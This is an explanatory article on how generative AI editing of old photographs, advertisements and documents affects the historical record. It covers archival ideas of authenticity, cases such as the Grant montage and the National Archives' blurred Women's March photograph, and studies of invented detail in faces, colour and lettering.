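# Generative AI Editing of Historical Photographs, Advertisements and Documents, and the Integrity of the Historical Record

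## What makes an old photograph, advertisement or document trustworthy as a record?

Generative AI editing of historical material uses image models to repair, sharpen, colour, enlarge or rewrite old photographs, advertisements and documents. A person uploads a scan, types an instruction and gets a finished picture in seconds. The model fills gaps with plausible content, so some of the detail in the picture may never have been in the source. The same tools also produce "old" photographs from a typed description alone. An altered photograph usually has an original that a sceptic can compare it with, which an invented photograph lacks, so the two pose different problems for anyone trying to work out what happened in the past.

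Archivists have a fairly settled vocabulary for explaining why people trust old items. A *record* is a photograph, advertisement, document or film that someone keeps as evidence of what people made, said or saw at a given time. Its *provenance* is the documented history of where it came from, who has held it and what has been done to it. When an institution digitises a print, it preserves one scan as the *master* and makes *derivatives* from it, such as the web image, the exhibition enlargement and the copy that a visitor downloads and puts into an editing tool.

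The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *authenticity* defines the term as the quality of being genuine and free from tampering. The glossary entry *authenticity* from InterPARES Trust, an international research project on digital records, gives a similar definition and adds a two-part test of identity and integrity. A record has identity if one can tell at any time what it is, who made it, when, and in the course of what business. It has integrity if it is whole or if one can tell what is missing. A photograph with a torn corner can still be authentic, as long as everyone can see that the corner is gone.

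A record can be authentic even if its contents are false. Suppose a library holds a magazine page from 1905 on which a manufacturer promises that his tonic cures consumption. The page is authentic if he placed that advertisement in that magazine in that year and nobody has changed it since, even though the tonic cured no one. A historian of medicine values the page for its false promise. If someone corrected the promise with an image editor, the page would be more truthful but useless as evidence of what the manufacturer told the public.

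Archivists use the word "reliability" for the truth of a record's contents and treat it as separate from authenticity. Kastenhofer (2015) calls truthfulness irrelevant to authenticity. An older glossary of the Society of American Archivists ties reliability to how someone created a document and authenticity to what happened to it afterwards. In *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Murray and Sternfeld (2026) make the same distinction for libraries, archives and museums. They leave the accuracy of a source to researchers and ask institutions to vouch only that the item is what they present it as.

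### Custody, documented change and repair

Archivists can assess an old record's authenticity by tracing who has held it since it was made. Hilary Jenkinson, the British archivist whose manual shaped the profession between the wars, held that authenticity depends on an unbroken line of custody from the body that created the records to its legitimate successors. As the Society of American Archivists summarises the reasoning, the creating body has an interest in protecting its records from tampering because it needs them to be what they seem to be.

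The presumption that records kept in unbroken custody are unaltered is reasonable for a land registry but poor for a government with something to hide. In 1937 the Soviet press printed a photograph of Stalin with Nikolai Yezhov, the head of his secret police. Yezhov then fell from favour, and three years later the picture appeared in print again without him (DJangi, 2024, *These manipulated photos are the original political deepfakes*). State employees in the art departments of official publications did most of this work. Unbroken custody shows who had the opportunity to change an item, but further evidence is needed to show that they didn't.

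Some of that evidence is physical. Archivists at the George W. Bush Presidential Library give the example of a typed document dated before the invention of the typewriter, which is a fake whatever its supposed history. The rest comes from written records of what custodians do. These records matter more for digital files, because archivists must sometimes move them to new formats to keep them readable, so "unchanged" cannot mean that every bit stays the same. According to Murray and Sternfeld, users expect the intellectual content to stay constant, though the presentation may change through digitisation or a new access copy. Libraries and archives log such changes in PREMIS, a metadata standard for recording what someone did to a digital object, when, and with which software.

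Conservators, who repair the physical object, have similar concerns. They prefer repairs that a later conservator can undo, because methods improve and some judgements turn out to be mistaken. They also want repairs to be distinguishable from the original, so that nobody mistakes the conservator's guess for the photographer's picture. A conservator may fill a torn corner with toned paper that blends in from across the room, but up close a viewer can see where the photograph stops and the repair begins. Generative restoration can be undone only if someone keeps the master, and it tends to conflict with the second preference because the usual aim is a result with no visible seam.

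### A general who was not there

People doctored photographs long before they had computers. A Library of Congress print titled "General Grant at City Point" shows Ulysses S. Grant on horseback in front of his troops at the Union headquarters in Virginia during the American Civil War. Grant never posed for the picture, which is a montage. In *General Ulysses Grant at City Point*, curators at the Metropolitan Museum of Art identify three negatives from 1864 as its sources. The head comes from an informal portrait of Grant, the rider's body is that of another Union general, Alexander McDowell McCook, and the soldiers in the background are Confederate prisoners in a camp. Levin Handy claimed copyright in the montage around 1902, about seventeen years after Grant's death.

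For a long time, no one at the Library of Congress questioned the print. According to DJangi, Kathryn Blackwell, a reading-room assistant, noticed that something looked wrong while refiling it in 2007. The Library's staff turned the investigation into a lesson, *Solving a Civil War Photograph Mystery*, which starts from the odd angle at which the head meets the body. Checking each of the three negatives separately would not have exposed the picture, because each was genuine and only their combination and the title were false.

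The Library of Congress catalogue entry for *General Grant at City Point* keeps the print's old name but notes that it is a montage and does not show Grant at City Point. Readers who see the note can use the print as an authentic record of a picture somebody composed around 1902, though not as a record of 1864. Whether an item is authentic depends on what it is presented as, and a sentence of description can determine that.

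### The National Archives and the 2017 Women's March

The best-documented recent case is a display at the US National Archives and Records Administration, which keeps the permanent records of the federal government. It involved no AI and no damage to any original. In May 2019 the agency opened an exhibition on women's suffrage at its museum in Washington. The display hung in the lobby outside and was lenticular, meaning a ridged print that changes from one picture to another as the viewer walks past. One picture was an archival photograph of the 1913 suffrage march, and the other was Mario Tama's photograph of the Women's March of January 2017, which the agency had licensed from Getty Images. Both photographers had stood at the same place on Pennsylvania Avenue.

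The agency's inspector general later identified the four protest signs that staff had blurred in Tama's picture. Staff had obscured the word "Trump" on two of them, which read "God Hates Trump" and "Trump & GOP - Hands Off Women", according to *NARA’s Use of the 2017 Women’s March Image* (Springs, 2020). The other two referred to women's anatomy, and one of them read "This Pussy Grabs Back", a reply to a notorious remark by Trump. Without his name and that reply, visitors could see a huge, angry crowd but might have some difficulty telling why it was angry.

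In August 2017 exhibition staff showed the concept to David Ferriero, the Archivist of the United States. He liked it, but he worried that the photograph was not from the agency's own holdings and that it might draw a non-partisan agency into a partisan argument. Others worried about the language on the signs in a family museum. Staff took these concerns as direction and decided on the blurring themselves. Springs found no evidence that Ferriero had explicitly ordered it, no evidence of political influence, and no documented approval of the final image by Ferriero or anyone acting for him. *National Archives Doctors Women’s March Photo, Apologizes*, in Library Journal, cites an earlier Washington Post report that Ferriero took part in discussions about the exhibit and supported the blurring. That report is only just compatible with Springs's findings.

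Getty approved the edits too, although its standard licence allows customers to modify photographs only by blurring obscenities for public display. BuzzFeed News' *A Getty Rep Reviewed And Approved The National Archives' Altered Women's March* describes emails, later released by the National Archives, in which a museum employee sent mock-ups to a Getty representative, who approved them, including the blurring of the president's name. Getty's approval settled the licensing question but did not help visitors who wanted to know what the marchers had written.

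The display hung for eight months. Then Joe Heim, a Washington Post reporter, noticed the blurring during a chance visit, according to The New York Times' *National Archives apologizes for altering image of 2017 Women's March* (2020). He found Tama's original and compared it with the displayed version, as Mother Jones describes in *How a Reporter Discovered the Doctored Photo From the 2017 Women's March* (2020). An agency spokesperson told him that staff had altered the image "so as not to engage in current political controversy". The Post published the story on 17 January 2020. The agency took the display down and apologised the next day.

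The Society of American Archivists (2020) called the alteration "fraudulent and deceptive". It cited its code of ethics, which bars archivists from wilfully altering records "to conceal facts or distort evidence" and requires them to thoroughly document any action that might change the records in their care. *Responses and Retrospectives* (Brett, 2020) describes an open letter of protest from the Concerned Archivists Alliance that gathered more than 200 signatures. The American Historical Association (2020) wrote to Ferriero that once staff choose an object for display, professional standards forbid altering it, apart from occasional minor cropping for publicity.

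In the National Archives' *Accepting Responsibility, Working to Rebuild Your Trust* (2020), Ferriero rejected the defence that the photograph was not an archival record but a commercially licensed image, used as a promotional graphic outside the gallery. He wrote that an archives must present materials without alteration "whether they are ours or not". Read literally, the code of ethics might not cover the photograph, since the passage that the Society quoted concerns records in an archivist's care. The historians accepted that Tama's original was safe at Getty and unaltered, but still objected because the museum had shown an altered document as if it were accurate, with no note of what staff had changed or why.

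Hardly anyone who looks at a historical photograph sees the master. Visitors see an enlargement on a wall or a file on a screen, and they trust it because of the institution that put it there. Altering a display copy can therefore make people doubt holdings that nobody has touched. After the agency blurred a lobby graphic, one person who commented on Ferriero's post, and who had spent much of a degree working in a state archive, wondered what else the agency had doctored, edited or removed. That is a single comment, and plenty of others praised the apology.

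On 19 January staff hung a photograph of the 1913 march in the empty space, with the apology beside it. On 22 January they added the unaltered 2017 picture, and they ordered a new lenticular print without the blurring. Springs, reporting in May, traced the episode to weak controls. The agency's guidance on exhibit standards dated from June 1986, staff had not been following it, and the process did not require a supervisor's documented approval. Ferriero promised a new directive. Ten months later, three of the review's recommendations were still open, according to the NARA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021).

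Another commenter asked the agency to keep the altered display, since it was now part of the institution's history. That was sound archival thinking, because the blurred picture is still a good record of what the National Archives once displayed, even though, like the Grant montage, it is worthless as a record of the event it appears to show.

### Three grades of AI involvement

One sentence beside the lobby display would have been enough to explain that staff had blurred four signs. AI editing is harder to describe, because the same button may adjust the contrast in one photograph and put a made-up face in another. In August 2026 the Federal Agencies Digital Guidelines Initiative (FADGI), a group of US agencies that writes guidance on digitisation, proposed a vocabulary for describing it. The draft, FADGI's *TCR4CAP* (2026), has three grades, which the examples below apply to the photograph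 of the 1913 march.

| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | AI supports a process that a person directs, and does not intentionally create, remove, replace or substantially alter meaningful content | Software corrects the exposure of a faded scan |
| AI-modified | AI materially alters the content, but the result still derives substantially from an existing source | A model paints new spectators into a torn corner |
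| AI-generated | AI produces all or a substantial part of the meaningful content from prompts or other inputs | A user types "suffrage march, Washington, 1913" and gets a scene that no camera recorded |

The word "meaningful" is hard to apply in less clear cases. FADGI lists noise reduction as assistance, and the specks in a studio portrait probably are noise. In a crowd scene, however, some of the specks may be the lettering on a distant placard. Noise reduction can then remove text that a researcher wants to read, without the person running the software ever knowing it was there.

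The word "intentionally" in the definition is also a problem. Someone who asks a tool only to sharpen a blurred face intends no change of content, but the tool may add eyelashes and teeth that the film did not capture. Read literally, the definition could leave that edit in the mildest grade. FADGI's plainer test for the middle grade is whether AI changed meaningful content while a source remained the basis of the result. This test works better because it depends on what happened to the picture rather than on the operator's purpose. FADGI's examples also leave colourising open. Correcting the balance of a faded colour slide is assistance. Adding colour to a black-and-white print looks much more like modification, because it supplies colours for dresses and banners that the photographer did not record, though many people who do it would call it cosmetic.

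Whether a picture counts as modified or generated depends on how much of the source survives, and FADGI sets no percentage. The grade also doesn't measure how misleading a picture is. If someone made the Grant montage today by asking a model to merge the three negatives, it would arguably count as AI-modified, since nearly everything in it would come from real photographs. A schoolbook illustration generated from a prompt and captioned as AI-generated would get the highest grade but deceive nobody.

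## What does a generative editor do to an old image?

To restore an old photograph, an AI tool has to work backwards from the faded print to the picture as it was before the lens, the chemistry and years of storage degraded it. Engineers call this an *inverse problem*. If *x* is the picture before the damage and *y* is a scan of the damaged version, the editor combines *y* with patterns from the pictures in its training data and returns an estimate of *x*.

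### Many pictures fit one scan

Some damage is easy to reverse. If a volunteer scans a negative and forgets to invert the tones, a program can flip every value and recover the right picture exactly, because only one picture fits the scan. A torn corner is harder to restore, because the rest of the print would look the same whether the corner had shown a lamp post, a child or a bare wall. Blur causes a similar problem on a smaller scale, since two faces that differed only in their eyelashes can look identical once blurred.

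Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, trace invented detail to this surplus of possible answers. They define a restoration's "inherent uncertainty" as a measure of how widely the possible originals still vary given *y*. This uncertainty is zero for the uninverted negative. For a damaged image, it depends on what the damage destroyed, and no choice of software reduces it.

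The model still has to return one picture. In the language of probability, each candidate has a weight:

weight of *x* = p(*y* given *x*) × p(*x*)

The first factor is the chance that *x*, after the damage, would look like the scan. The second is how common pictures like *x* are. In the torn corner, the lamp post, the child and the wall are all equally consistent with the surviving scan, so the choice among them depends on the second factor. The model estimates that factor from its training data, so what appears in the corner depends partly on which photographs the developers collected.

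A generative editor may fill gaps in a historical image with details from the wrong place or period. In *Photorealistic Texture Contextual Fill-In*, Richtr (2024) worked on photographs of Most, a Czech city largely demolished for coal mining in the 1960s and 1970s. Richtr warns that if the training set lacks buildings of the right kind, the software may fill gaps with contemporary patterns, an unintended "modernization" of the street. In *Genealogists Warn that AI Image Generators Threaten Historical Records*, Myers gives the example of a faded church in the background, which a model may rebuild from thousands of churches from other places and periods.

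More evidence about the same scene narrows down what the missing part of an image could have shown. A second print, the negative or another copy of the same advertisement may show details that even a better model could only guess. Film restorers often have this kind of evidence in the neighbouring frames. Andreose, Lis and Toniato, in *Plausibility is All You Need*, cut the ruined frames out of a 19-second fragment of *The Rival Sculptors*, an American short film from 1911, and had two AI models generate replacements from the frames on either side. Smooth movement in one direction came out well, even across several missing frames. Erratic gestures produced ghosting, which made the protagonist's face unrecognisable in one frame. Where whole stretches of film were gone, nobody could tell how many frames were missing, and the result was smooth but did not match the story. Andreose and colleagues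 say that even the successful new frames are only plausible and do not recover lost information.

### Why the sharper picture is the less accurate one

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that accuracy and realism conflict in restoration whenever the damage has destroyed information. For example, suppose a stain completely hides a pixel that was equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) in the original. Accuracy is usually measured by the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the restored value and the true value, averaged over many such pixels.

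If the software always chooses mid-grey (0.5), it is off by 0.5 every time, so its mean squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, the lowest possible. If it chooses black or white at random, it is exactly right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its mean squared error is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. The random choice looks like part of the original photograph, in which this pixel was never grey, but its error is twice as high because squaring penalises one large miss more than two misses half the size.

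Intermediate answers exist too. In 2021 Freirich and colleagues found a formula for the lowest error possible at each level of realism, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates:

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

P measures how far the software's answers, taken together, are from the values in real pictures, and it is zero when the two sets match. D* is the lowest possible error, and P* is the value of P for the answers that achieve it. The formula holds for P between zero and P*. For the stained pixel, D* is 0.25 and P* is 0.5.

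| Answer | Distance from real values (P) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Always mid-grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Dark grey (0.25) or light grey (0.75) at random | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Black (0) or white (1) at random | 0 | 0.5 |

The same is true of photographs. The answer with the least squared error is an average of all the pictures that fit the scan, weighted by how likely each one is, and an average of many sharp pictures is blurry. To get a sharp result, the software has to pick one of them. Blau and Michaeli also proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. The error is exactly twice the minimum if the software draws its answer from the possible originals in proportion to how likely each one is. When they compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, the most realistic ones had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate.

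Squared error favours the grey answer, which is never right, over the random answer, which is right half the time. Counting exact matches instead has a different drawback. If nine such pixels in ten were white, answering white every time would get the most exact matches, but every black pixel would disappear. Blau and Michaeli observed this in pictures made of 100 small tiles, most of which held a handwritten digit while a few were blank. They added noise and had a program return the most probable original. As the noise increased, more tiles came back blank. On an old photograph, the equivalent would be the loss of whatever is unusual about it. According to their proof, accuracy and realism conflict under every measure of error, although the conflict tends to be milder for measures that capture what a picture shows.

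Cohen and colleagues found the same factor of two when they measured how unpredictable the errors are rather than how large they are. They proved that perfect realism involves at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem.

Where the scan still determines what the original showed, the minimum error is zero, and doubling it adds nothing, so an editor can be both sharp and right. Elsewhere, the error is double the minimum when the software draws from the possible originals in the right proportions. A model that learned mostly from recent photographs will draw in the wrong proportions for a photograph from 1890, and its error may be more than double the minimum.

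Another reason for a historian to prefer the grey pixel is that anyone can see it is a gap. Once the software replaces it with black or white, the restored picture no longer shows where the original photograph lacked detail.

### From copied patches to a whole new picture

Older software filled gaps by copying. The user marks the damaged area, called the *mask*. The program takes a small square at the edge of the mask, searches the rest of the photograph for one that closely matches its visible part, and copies that square in. It repeats this inwards until nothing is missing. A scratch across a brick wall is filled with bricks from further along the wall. These bricks are still invented, because nobody knows exactly what was there, but all the material comes from the same photograph. Richtr calls the results conservative, with few speculative additions, though the method copes poorly with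 complicated structures. If a torn corner held the only child in the picture, the program has no child to copy and will probably fill the corner with background such as pavement.

Diffusion models do not have that limit. Developers train them by adding random noise to a huge number of pictures and teaching the model to remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove a little at each step until a picture emerges. In a common method for inpainting with a mask, the software also replaces everything outside the mask at each step with the original picture, at the same level of noise, so that the model fills the hole with something that fits the real surroundings. A second run from different noise may put a lamp post where the first put a child. Each run produces one of the possible originals at random, much like the random choice between black and white.

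Most people who restore a family photograph today do not draw a mask at all. They upload the picture and type a request. A common design for such an editor works like this:

1. The software resizes the scan if necessary and converts it into a compressed set of numbers.
2. It converts the typed instruction into numbers as well.
3. It starts from random noise covering the entire frame and removes the noise in steps, with the scan and the instruction as guides.
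4. It expands the result into a new picture.

A generative editor redraws every pixel of the image, including those in parts the user didn't ask to change. In a good result, most of the new image closely resembles the scan because the scan guided every step.

Myers describes two edits of a portrait of Margaret Thompson from around 1885. Mark Thompson, who belongs to a coalition of genealogists concerned with AI, made the first in Photoshop in about 2020, converting the portrait to black and white, adjusting the contrast and removing spots. In September 2025 he gave the same three tasks to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The new version had a different mouth, nose and neckline and a distorted ear, and her brooch was gone. Under the draft federal vocabulary, all three requests would probably count as assistance. It is unclear from the comparison why the brooch vanished, though the model may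 have treated it as a spot.

Such changes happen for two general reasons. First, Zalewski, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *PromptPack*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, point out that an instruction in everyday language rarely specifies which pixels may change. Their example is "add a scarf to the dog", which leaves open whether the dog's pose may shift a little and whether lettering in the background must stay identical. "Restore this photograph" leaves far more open. Second, the compression in the first step loses some information about the whole frame, so even an area the model was instructed to leave alone can come back slightly different.

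In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much an editor changes outside the object it is asked to edit. They ran 1,053 test edits through Qwen-Image-Edit, an openly available editor, and compared the pictures before and after, outside a hand-drawn mask around the object. With pictures 512 pixels on a side, the typical difference corresponded to about a quarter of the range from black to white. It grew to about a third when they ran each result through the editor again. At 1,024 pixels on a side, the size that suits this editor best, a single edit of a smaller sample produced a difference of about 8%.

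Those figures overstate the visible damage. If an editor shifts or enlarges the whole frame by a few pixels, nearly every pixel changes even though the scene looks the same. Jiang and colleagues observed the picture zooming in over repeated rounds. They also tested only one editor, and others may follow the source more closely. The marking guide for *DLEBench* (2026), a test of edits to small objects, distinguishes models that base an edit on the original picture from those that regenerate the scene from scratch.

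### Pasting the edit back onto the scan

There is a simple way to stop an editor from changing the rest of the picture. After it has produced its new version, a program takes only the masked area from that version and puts it onto the scan. For each pixel, with a mask value W of 1 inside the area and 0 outside:

result = W × new pixel + (1 − W) × old pixel

Outside the mask, this comes to 0 × new + 1 × old, which is exactly the old pixel, whatever the editor did there. Jiang and colleagues confirmed that the area outside the mask stayed bit-for-bit identical. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) also reports fewer unintended changes when a mask protects the rest of the picture, in both Qwen-Image-Edit and a second editor, Step1X-Edit. Saving the result as an ordinary JPEG ends this guarantee, because JPEG compression changes pixels across the whole image again.

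Pasting usually leaves a visible seam. The editor has redrawn the whole scene with slightly different tones and positions, so its patch rarely lines up perfectly with the scan. Jiang and colleagues calibrated an automatic seam check on properly edited pictures, and it rejected all of their pasted results. Conservators might not mind a faint seam, because they prefer repairs to be detectable, but most users will want it removed. Software can do this by lowering W gradually from 1 to 0 across a narrow border, where the result is a blend of old and new. For a similar reason, Zalewski and colleagues sort pixels into those to modify, those to keep, and those that may change if a shadow or an edge requires it.

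An editor can change anything inside the mask, so the mask's accuracy matters. Jiang and colleagues examined 90 edits in which a face or lettering lay close to the area to be edited. When software drew the masks, simple pasting still altered a face or text in 48% of cases. Those masks overlapped poorly with the ones people drew. Adding a separate check for faces and text, and shrinking the mask when the check failed, reduced the figure to 2%, but the system then made no edit in about a third of cases.

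Products released in late 2026 have begun to include this protection. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), an October announcement, promises that "pixel restoration" in the company's online service preserves unedited regions exactly. People who download the model and run it at home may have to do the pasting themselves. *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), which the company published on 3 December, promises that everything outside the area the user brushes over stays intact. Ideogram advertises that version 4.6, released in November, leaves the rest of the image untouched when it makes an edit, and the mask is optional.

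OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) promises greater precision and consistent characters from one edit to the next. That is a weaker commitment than matching a scan pixel for pixel, since a face can stay consistent across a cartoon or an advertising campaign without exactly reproducing the original. The difference matters because people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, although the company does not say how many are edits of old photographs.

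The companies wrote all of these descriptions themselves, with modern customers in mind. Black Forest Labs demonstrates its mask by turning one auditorium seat yellow and replacing a hiker's jacket. Anyone who has kept the original scan can check that the edit stayed inside the mask by subtracting one file from the other, since every difference outside the mask should be zero.

### The arithmetic of enlargement and compression

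Enlarging a picture to four times its width and height turns each source pixel into a block of 16. The source holds one measurement for that block, so the equivalent of 15 in every 16 output pixels, about 94%, was never measured. The share is three in four when the width and height are doubled, and 63 in 64 when they are enlarged eight times.

The one measurement does restrict the block a little, because it fixes the average. Suppose the source pixel is mid-grey and each of the 16 new pixels can be only black or white. Eight must then be black and eight white, which allows 12,870 arrangements. Some would make the edge of a collar and others the stroke of a letter. Neighbouring blocks rule out many arrangements but usually leave more than one.

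Conventional enlargement fills in new pixels with weighted averages of nearby ones, so the result looks soft. A generative enlarger produces one specific arrangement of them instead. In *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026) show a car number plate on which AI zoom turned an R into an A and an M into an N, and made an 8 look like a B. In another example, a face came out with a different gaze and a different mouth. They consider most invented detail harmless because it only makes edges and texture crisper, but the chance of invented content rises with the zoom.

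Many people copy old prints with a phone. If the phone's camera software applies AI zoom or AI enhancement for dim light, the copy may contain invented detail before anyone opens an editor. The owner would then treat that copy as the original.

Compression also reduces the amount of data in the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the method of running diffusion on a compressed version of the image, which greatly reduced the computing needed. Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this type from 2022, worked on pictures of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers. Its compressor reduced these to a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, or 16,384 numbers, a 48th of the original count. Each square of 8 × 8 pixels became four numbers.

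The four numbers are finer-grained than the 192 they replace, so the loss of information is smaller than 48 to one. The loss was still severe for small details. A newspaper headline might survive, but a caption with letters eight pixels high was encoded in a single row of those squares. The decoder rebuilt the strokes from those few numbers, relying partly on what lettering usually looks like.

Newer models keep more of the image. Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, stores 16 numbers per square instead of four, which lowers the ratio to 12 to one. Some detail is still lost, and Zalewski and colleagues, who worked with editors based on Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models, had to restore the protected pixels from the source after decoding.

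Pictures have also become much larger. FLUX 3.1 produces up to 16 megapixels, according to Black Forest Labs, about 60 times as many pixels as Stable Diffusion did in 2022. A face in a group portrait can therefore occupy many more squares, if the scan has enough detail to fill them. If it doesn't, the model fills the extra pixels with invented detail.

Archival scans can exceed even that size. An 8 × 10 inch print scanned at 600 pixels per inch is 4,800 × 6,000 pixels, or 28.8 megapixels. An editor with a 16-megapixel limit can return the whole print only at a reduced size, so the result loses measured detail in addition to gaining invented detail. Cropping the damaged area at full size, editing only that crop and pasting it back avoids the problem.

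### Colour, faces and small lettering

Colour is the plainest case of missing information. A black-and-white photograph holds one brightness value at each point, and a colour picture needs three. A common conversion formula for digital images is:

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the brightest pure red and a medium green with a value of 130 both convert to a grey of 76. An ordinary digital picture can hold about 16.8 million colours but only 256 greys, so on average 65,536 colours share each grey. Recovering the original colours is even harder with old photographs, because the formula that relates colour to grey may be unknown. Many early plates and films barely responded to red light, so a scarlet sash could come out nearly black.

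Knowledge of the world resolves some of the ambiguity. Grass is generally green, so a model trained on many images of lawns will usually get their colour about right. But a dress, a shop sign or a regimental facing could have been any of several colours. If the candidates are red and green, a muddy colour between them minimises the expected error, while a vivid red looks more realistic but may be wrong. Richtr notes that the original colours are usually unknown and that different colourising methods can give very different results. That disagreement is useful because two incompatible versions of the same dress show that at least one is invented.

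Tiny differences in a face carry a lot of meaning. In the back row of a school photograph, a face may be 20 pixels wide, with a pixel or two for each pupil. A change that hardly affects the average error can redirect someone's gaze or turn a set mouth into a smile, and relatives will notice that the face no longer looks like their relative. Errors in faces matter more than errors in foliage, which only produce different leaves, because the model has learned from so many faces that it can always produce a convincing one, and the result looks like a different person.

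Restoring lettering is risky for a different reason. A reader can see that a blurred digit is uncertain, but a model may replace it with a clear digit that is wrong. If a model turns 1913 into 1918 on a handbill, the document now has the wrong date, yet only a few dozen pixels change, so a measure that averages over the page barely registers the error. In long words, the legible letters limit what the others can be, which gives some protection against such errors. Prices, dates, house numbers and surnames have much less of this protection, and they are often what a researcher has come to the document to read.

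## Which details do AI restorations get wrong, and how often?

Counting the errors in a restoration requires an undamaged copy of the picture, which rarely exists for an old photograph. *Self-Supervised Selective-Guided Diffusion Model for Old-Photo Face Restoration* (2025) introduced VintageFace, a set of 300 old portraits with no undamaged versions, so restorations of them are scored mostly on how good the faces look. Many researchers therefore start with sharp modern photographs, damage them with software and measure how close each restoration comes to the original. This gives exact figures, but simulated blur and noise only roughly resemble scratches, mould and fading.

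In *How far have we gone in Generative Image Restoration?*, Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 147 good photographs they had degraded themselves and 207 pictures that were already in poor condition, including old photographs and film. Then 56 people scored the 7,080 results. One of the scores measures whether the content is correct, from 0 for an object that is missing or unrecognisable to 4 for one that looks natural and fully matches the input. A 3 means minor distortions and a 2 means significant ones.

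The table gives the average content scores of two models. HYPIR, a specialist restoration model, got the best overall marks. Nano Banana is another name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the Google editor that removed Margaret Thompson's brooch.

| Material | HYPIR | Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Large faces | 3.14 | 2.79 |
| Small faces | 2.89 | 2.11 |
| Crowds | 2.40 | 1.30 |
| Text | 2.56 | 2.33 |
| Printed media | 2.50 | 1.93 |
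| Old black-and-white photographs | 3.03 | 2.52 |
| Old colour photographs | 3.00 | 2.36 |
| Old film | 2.85 | 2.24 |

Even HYPIR's average on old photographs was equivalent to a minor distortion in every picture. The differences between subjects are less certain, because the 147 degraded photographs covered 21 subjects, an average of seven each. The raters also judged each result against the damaged input. They could mark down a twisted face or a meaningless word, but they might have given full marks to a natural-looking face that belonged to somebody else.

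### Faces

In *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026) tested whether a restored face still looks like the same person. They blurred, shrank or darkened clear photographs, had several AI editors restore them, and used a face-recognition program to compare each result with the undamaged picture. A perfect restoration would score 1. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 averaged 0.67, and Nano Banana 2, the successor to the Google model in the table, averaged 0.71. Both did worse as the damage increased. The scores measure similarity, not the percentage of faces restored correctly, and a relative may judge a likeness differently from the program.

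GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 both scored lower on small faces than on larger ones across restoration and other kinds of editing. GPT-Image-2's score fell from about 0.71 on larger faces to 0.56 on faces less than a tenth of the picture's height, and Nano Banana 2's fell from about 0.70 to 0.49. Most faces in a school photograph or a street scene are that small.

Repeated editing also made the results worse. GPT-Image-2's score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 after four successive edits. Those edits included turning the subject's head and adding sunglasses, so four rounds of gentle repair would probably do less harm, but each round would still start with the errors of the last. Myers advises prompting the tool again when it loses a detail like the brooch. Starting from the original scan would be safer than reusing the tool's previous result.

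Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells a remedy that builds a profile of someone's face from several photographs and supplies it to the editing model. With this profile, both models averaged 0.81 on restoration. A company's test of its own product deserves some suspicion, but some improvement is plausible because the profile contains real information about the person. *MeInTime* (2026) describes a similar method for historical photographs, where the only other pictures may show the person at a different age. A family could use a sharp portrait of a woman at 50 to guide the repair of a damaged one of her at 20.

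Ren and colleagues also asked people to choose between results. Every rater was either the subject or someone who knew the subject personally, because strangers miss subtle features. The same test can't be done for a portrait from 1885, because no such raters are alive.

Genealogists have run less formal tests on family portraits. Myers reports that repeated trials changed facial features, clothing and background objects. Steve Little, who directs the National Genealogical Society's AI programme, found an AI reconstruction of his grandfather, Warren Dean Lawrence, "troubling". McCarthy, in *AI Does Not “Restore” or “Repair” Photos*, quotes Little as saying that only the original shows his grandfather. In Little's view, the tool had used the photograph as a starting point for a convincing but fake person. McCarthy noticed that the teeth were different and thought the eyes had swapped places.

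Other family historians like the results. Genea-Musings (2025) asked ChatGPT to brighten and colour a faded 1890s picture of the blogger's grandfather as a little boy on a sled, with other relatives around him, and called the result "a beautiful photograph". It may well be a good likeness too, but the blogger never saw him at that age and so can't check it from memory. Both the complaints and the praise come from pictures that people chose to publish, so they show what can happen to a portrait but not how often it happens.

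### Lettering

Restoration can make lettering easier to notice but harder to read correctly. *Text-Aware Image Restoration with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a test on modern photographs of scenes containing text. The researchers damaged the photographs at three levels of severity, restored them with several models and used text-reading programs to look for words. The table shows some results for one of these programs. The last two columns are scores out of 100 that count a word only if the program found it and read it correctly.

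| Version of the picture | Text found, mild damage (%) | Found and read, mild damage | Found and read, severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged, not restored | 29.5 | 24.3 | 12.2 |
| Restored with SeeSR | 61.9 | 20.2 | 13.4 |
| Restored with DiffBIR | 56.4 | 23.1 | 13.9 |
| Restored with SUPIR | 49.5 | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| Restored with TeReDiff | 58.3 | 26.6 | 19.6 |

On the undamaged pictures, the text-recognition program found 86.9% of the text and scored 71.8 for reading it. After mild damage, all eight general-purpose restorers tested made more text detectable but lowered the reading score below that of the damaged pictures. After severe damage, four of the eight improved the reading score slightly. A second program gave the same pattern.

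In pictures restored with SUPIR, fewer than half of the places where the text-detection program found text matched real text, compared with 92% in the undamaged pictures. SUPIR had turned other marks and textures into something that resembled writing.

These results suggest reading the raw scan of a faded handbill first, then treating any restored version as a source of guesses to check against the scan. They apply less to handwriting, because the test used printed words such as those on signs. A historian who knows a town's names and trades might also get more from a blurred line than a text-recognition program does.

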